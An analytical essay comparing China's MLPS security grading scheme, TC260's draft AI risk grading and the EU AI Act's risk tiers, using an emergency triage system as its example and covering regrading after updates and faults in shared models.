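Having five grades is poor evidence that the AI scheme derives from MLPS, because many risk scales have five. TC260's general standard for assessing information security risk, GB/T 20984, has five and also considers how likely an incident is. The names of the AI grades suggest a link to China's Emergency Response Law, which sorts disasters and accidents into four grades, 一般, 较大, 重大 and 特别重大. The practice guide uses these four terms for its upper grades and adds "low" beneath them, whereas MLPS levels are numbered.

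The rule that the highest result decides the grade is more distinctive, but it too has a more direct source than MLPS. The practice guide cites GB/T 43697, the 2024 national standard on grading data, which follows the same rule. If MLPS influenced the AI grades at all, it may have done so through data grading.

The maturity rule has a closer counterpart in MLPS, under which a cloud provider's level must be at least as high as that of any system it hosts. The practice guide similarly requires an organisation's maturity to be at least as high as the application's grade. Both rules stop an operator from entrusting a sensitive system to a weak supplier. The two are strikingly similar, though a committee could easily arrive at such a rule independently.

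TC260 had the opportunity to borrow from MLPS, since it also maintains the scheme's grading guide. The police, who run MLPS, are much less visible in the AI work. The practice guide lists 22 drafting organisations, including banks, technology companies and the National Health Commission's statistics centre, but none under the Ministry of Public Security. For Framework 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) singles out a CAC data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies. People who knew MLPS well probably influenced the design of the AI grades, but no known TC260 publication establishes this.

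### Where MLPS already covers AI

The hospital group does not need to resolve any of this before securing its triage system. The practice guide's annex confirms that AI applications have no exemption from MLPS. The annex attaches no conditions to MLPS, although it does to some other duties. The rules on personal information, for example, apply only where an application processes such information.

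The triage system's level 3 duties therefore apply whatever risk grade the AI receives, and a high risk grade would not by itself raise the MLPS level. If the group retrained its model and the new version began to miss strokes, the risk grade might rise while the MLPS level stayed at 3. Expanding to other cities could raise both.

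## Whether the scheme is a sound model for AI, and how the EU's tiers differ

MLPS protects the triage system against intruders and breakdowns. Chinese legal scholars have usually looked to foreign precedent when considering whether China should grade the other harms of AI in the same way. The precedent they discuss most is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which imposes heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI.

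### Which precedents Chinese scholars invoke

Huang Hai and Wang Shuai (2024), in *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, argue that China should learn from the EU. They wrote that China had an early idea of graded AI governance but no detailed rules. TC260 has since begun to fill that gap with voluntary documents. They want a dedicated AI law based on proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should match the risk it addresses. Each grade would carry its own duties and liabilities, and companies could test new products in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with some rules relaxed.

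Song Hualin (2025), in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, uses the same principle to justify grading in risk regulation generally. The legislature would set a broad framework and agencies would write the detailed criteria. High risks would call for licences or bans, while low risks would call for filing or disclosure. Song warns that regulators may choose poor indicators and neglect risks they have graded as low.

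*欧盟与美国的人工智能治理模式比较与对中国的政策启示* (Shen Peng, Gong Jin and Gong Chen, 2025) proposes a graded list that closely follows the EU's. AI with little or no ethical risk would go through simple procedures, supervision would tighten as the risk grew, and the state would ban AI whose risk was unacceptable. MLPS has no equivalent ban. It gives level 5 systems the most protection because losing them would severely harm the country.

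Other scholars see the EU Act mainly as a warning. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, argue that its fixed tiers are poorly suited to a changing technology. They would grade each use by its audience, the maturity of the technology, the probability and reach of an accident, and the rights at stake. Driverless cars might start as high-risk and move to a lower grade as the technology and roads improved. They also criticise China's existing rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI for mentioning grading in passing without giving workable criteria.

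The criticism that the EU's tiers are too fixed is partly right. The EU AI Act mostly grades uses, so one model can fall into different tiers, and the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses. But a triage product with ten years of excellent results would stay in the high-risk tier as long as its use remained on the list. Grading by scenario would let it move to a lower tier if someone had the data and authority to decide when.

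In *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), Ding Xiaodong also prefers regulation by scenario and calls the EU's grading unscientific and rigid. Ding would regulate whoever applies the AI, or the product that contains it, and leave more of the commercial risk to lawsuits after harm occurs. This approach would give a patient injured by the triage system a remedy, but it might do little to stop the hospital from buying a poor model. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the journal *二十一世紀*, likewise warns against basing a law on a list of risks, because AI systems differ so much in capability and setting.

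Some proposals draw on China's own regulatory experience. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, wants lawmakers to learn from China's earlier internet legislation and borrow selectively from abroad. *常态化监管与算法分类分级治理模式更新* (2024) bases algorithm grading on China's routine supervision of the digital economy. Neither abstract mentions MLPS.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote an unofficial bill in August 2023 that comes closer to the logic of MLPS. The bill, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would require companies to get a permit to develop or provide AI on a "negative list" and to file all other AI with the regulator. The list depends on AI's importance to the economy and society, and on the harm that would follow if it were "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired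 and utilized".

That is almost the same test that the 2021 Data Security Law uses for grading data. The drafters probably adapted it from there, although they name no source in the article. If the regulator put emergency triage on the list, a supplier would need a permit before starting development. The supplier would have to be a Chinese legal entity headed by a Chinese citizen, with staff qualified in quality control and human supervision. The regulator would normally decide within 45 days of accepting the application.

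By 2024, a second version of the bill and a rival scholars' draft had appeared. In *人工智能法* (2024), Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues debated what an AI law should contain. The journal's editors noted that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute.

Most of the people who explicitly argue from MLPS are those who run it. At the scheme's technical meeting in January 2026, the police ministry's MLPS centre and a national engineering centre released a white paper on applying the scheme to generative AI, as 马 reported. Thirty organisations helped write it, under the guidance of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau. It explores how to apply graded protection to these systems, which would extend MLPS to new technology without making it the template for a general AI law. The ministry has a clear interest in extending a scheme it controls.

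No independent scholar is known to have proposed MLPS as a template for grading AI risk, though the literature is large and someone may have. The debate is mostly about the EU AI Act, even among those who reject it.

### How the EU's tiers work

Commentators usually describe the Act as having four tiers. The top tier consists of banned uses, such as exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour, and scoring people on their social conduct. Xu and Zhang fear that the ban on subliminal manipulation could catch ordinary shopping recommendations. That seems unlikely, because the ban applies only where the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

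The high-risk tier covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", so the hospital group's software would be high-risk if a hospital in the EU used it.

A supplier can keep a listed system out of the tier if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and software that uses medical records to assess each patient's urgency almost certainly profiles them.

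Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, document the design and keep logs. They must also make human oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. A hospital that uses such a system has its own duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee it.

The next tier consists of transparency duties. For example, providers must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and must mark AI-generated content. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. Everything else counts as minimal risk. The Act does not define this category and mostly relies on voluntary codes for it.

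General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules. Their providers must supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

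The Act takes effect in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the original timetable, the transparency duties and the rules for listed high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. According to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology [CAICT], 2026), the new dates would depend on when technical standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in 2028. The proposed deadline for listed uses was 2 December 2027. The triage system's duties would have begun four months ago under the original timetable, but could still be a year away under the proposed one. A supplier would need to check the Act as amended before relying on either date.

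### The three methods compared

| | MLPS | TC260's draft grading standard | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Information systems, networks and collections of data | AI applications | Mainly uses of AI, with separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Whose harm counts | Individuals and organisations (up to level 2), the public, national security | People, organisations and society, across five domains | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
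| Whether likelihood counts | No | Yes, combined with severity | Yes, mainly when lawmakers choose the listed uses |
| Who decides | Operator proposes a level | Developer or operator | Lawmakers write the list, supplier applies it |
| Who checks | Experts, industry authority and police, from level 2 | Nobody reported | Supplier for most listed uses, outside bodies for some products, national authorities later |
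| Legal force | Mandatory | Draft, probably voluntary when final | Mandatory, in stages |
| Consequences | Baseline controls, tests and inspections that grow with the level | None in law so far | A ban, detailed duties, disclosure or no special duties |
| Triage system | Level 3 | Considerable or major | High-risk |

The EU method leaves the hospital and its supplier the least room to argue about the system's tier. Under either Chinese method, a careful description of the harm can change the result, whereas a triage system is on the EU's list however its supplier describes a failure. But a dangerous new use can stay outside the EU's high-risk tier until the Commission adds it to the list, unless product law already covers it.

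MLPS has a stronger outside check on the grade itself than the EU does. EU suppliers assess most listed uses themselves, although triage software would probably also count as a medical device and need an independent assessment. The EU fines are much larger. Shen and colleagues cite the maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but that is for banned uses. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, still far above the 2 million yuan maximum for an ordinary operator under China's Cybersecurity Law.

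### What would carry over from MLPS

The best reason to borrow from MLPS is that its administrative procedures already exist. Hospitals know how to file a system, testing bodies how to examine it, and the police how to inspect it. TC260's draft has no reported equivalent, so a regulator who wanted outside checks on AI grades could copy these steps.

Baseline controls that get stricter as the stakes rise would also meet the scholars' demand for proportionality, and lawmakers would not need the EU Act as a precedent for them. A hospital, for example, could run a simple appointment chatbot under light rules and spend its money on the triage system.

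Choosing the controls for each AI grade is harder. MLPS can require two-step login everywhere at level 3 because it makes a stolen password less useful in almost any hospital. CAICT points out that AI failures depend heavily on the setting and are hard to reproduce, which makes standard tests difficult to write. A regulator could copy the whole MLPS routine and still have little idea what a level 3 AI test should contain. The police's enforcement figures also do not show that the routine has made graded systems safer.

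An AI version of MLPS would also need a single body in charge, as MLPS has. *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (Ling Bin and Ma Runyi, 2025) describes Chinese AI regulation as a matrix of agencies, with the CAC in the lead and the police among several others. The police and the CAC might each seek to run the scheme.

### Harm without damage

An MLPS level doesn't account for mistakes that a system makes while working normally, because the scheme is meant to provide security. Under the Cybersecurity Law, it protects networks from "interference, damage, or unauthorized access" and keeps data from theft, leaks and tampering, according to the translation in Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to classified protection*. If the triage model learned from records in which doctors had underestimated women's heart attacks, it might rank women too low without any of these security failures.

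Wu Jiangxing raised this problem at the MLPS meeting. According to 马, Wu said that most current AI problems are internal failures with no attacker, so exercises in which one team attacks and another defends are of little use against them. He suggested that AI regulators copy the car industry's system of quality and safety supervision.

The available data support a weaker version of Wu's claim. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 523 cases from 2021 to 2024 with the help of six language models and human experts. The model caused the problem without malicious interference in 255 cases (49%), and an outsider deliberately triggered it in the other 268 (51%). The cases came from research papers and incident databases, so the split does not show how often each kind of harm occurs in practice. Still, a grading method that covered only attacks would miss about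 half of these cases.

One of their examples is close to the hospital's situation. Researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 common prescription drugs. Only 54% of the answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to severe harm or death. Jia and colleagues scored the case from 1 to 9 on five factors, using a method adapted from software security:

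- Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × users affected = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9
- Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × ease of triggering + 0.2 × discoverability = 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

Together these make the case high-risk, although nobody attacked the chatbot. So a security method can cover ordinary errors, but imperfectly. Under this formula, an error that is hard to discover gets a lower likelihood score, which makes sense for a flaw that an attacker must find first but much less sense for a wrong dose that a patient must notice.

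A defender of MLPS could reply that the cause of a failure hardly matters to its level. Emergency patients wait just as long whether an intruder or a bad update scrambled the queue, so level 3 is still a fair guide to how much is at stake. This reply works for services whose failure disrupts the public, but less well for AI that wrongs people one at a time, because MLPS caps harm to individuals at level 2.

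Even a system graded at the right level may face the wrong duties. Off-site backups, for example, don't correct a model that misses strokes. The ministry could fix this by adding a set of AI requirements to the baseline catalogue, as it did for cloud computing and connected devices, and the January white paper may be a step towards one. The requirements would have to cover error rates, differences between groups of patients and nurses' ability to overrule the ranking. Testers would then have to judge medical quality as well as security, which probably requires different people.

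### One model, many uses

A hospital might use the same language model to triage emergency patients, draft letters and answer questions about parking. Any single grade for the model would be too strict for the parking questions or too lax for triage.

The usual reply is to grade the application instead of the model. MLPS operators already grade whole systems by what they do, TC260's draft grades applications, and the EU's tiers depend mostly on intended use. This solves most of the problem, since the triage system can get a high grade and the parking assistant a low one.

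Grading each application separately does not deal with faults in a shared model. Suppose 40 hospitals build triage systems on one model that is bad at recognising strokes. Each would grade its own application by the harm to its own patients, and none would be responsible for the combined harm. The hospitals could not easily fix the fault either. CAICT notes that companies building on someone else's model often know little about its data or parameters, and can only add reference material or safety filters afterwards.

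The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models place some duties on the company that can make the repair. The heaviest duties depend on a compute threshold, which is a crude test because a small medical model can be dangerous in an emergency department. The maturity rule in TC260's January practice guide, like the MLPS rule for cloud providers, offers an alternative. If it extended to suppliers of underlying models, each supplier would have to meet the standard for the most sensitive application built on its model. That would cover the small medical model, but the supplier of a freely downloadable model may not know that a hospital is using it.

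### Changes after grading

A hospital's payroll system does much the same thing from year to year, but an AI model can change considerably with a single update. CAICT argues that fixed defences no longer work when capabilities develop this quickly and their limits are unclear.

All the main approaches provide for regrading in some form. MLPS adds a yearly test at level 3. The 2023 bill would require a new permit when technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users changed the risk. Under the EU Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the supplier planned and documented the change in advance.

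These rules work when the hospital makes the change itself. If it allowed the triage software to order tests for patients, it would know the change affected the risk and could regrade the software before switching the feature on. The rules work less well when an outside supplier updates the model. With monthly updates, a yearly test would examine one version in twelve. A full regrading every month would be expensive, but the hospital could run each new version on the same set of past emergency cases and regrade only if the results changed.

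The risk can also change while the software stays the same. Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing's *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* includes users' willingness to accept AI output in its assessment framework, which they tried out on clinical support. Nurses who check every ranking in the first month may check very few by the end of the year. That change would not come with a software update, so the hospital would need to track how often nurses overrule the system and treat a steep fall as a reason to regrade it.
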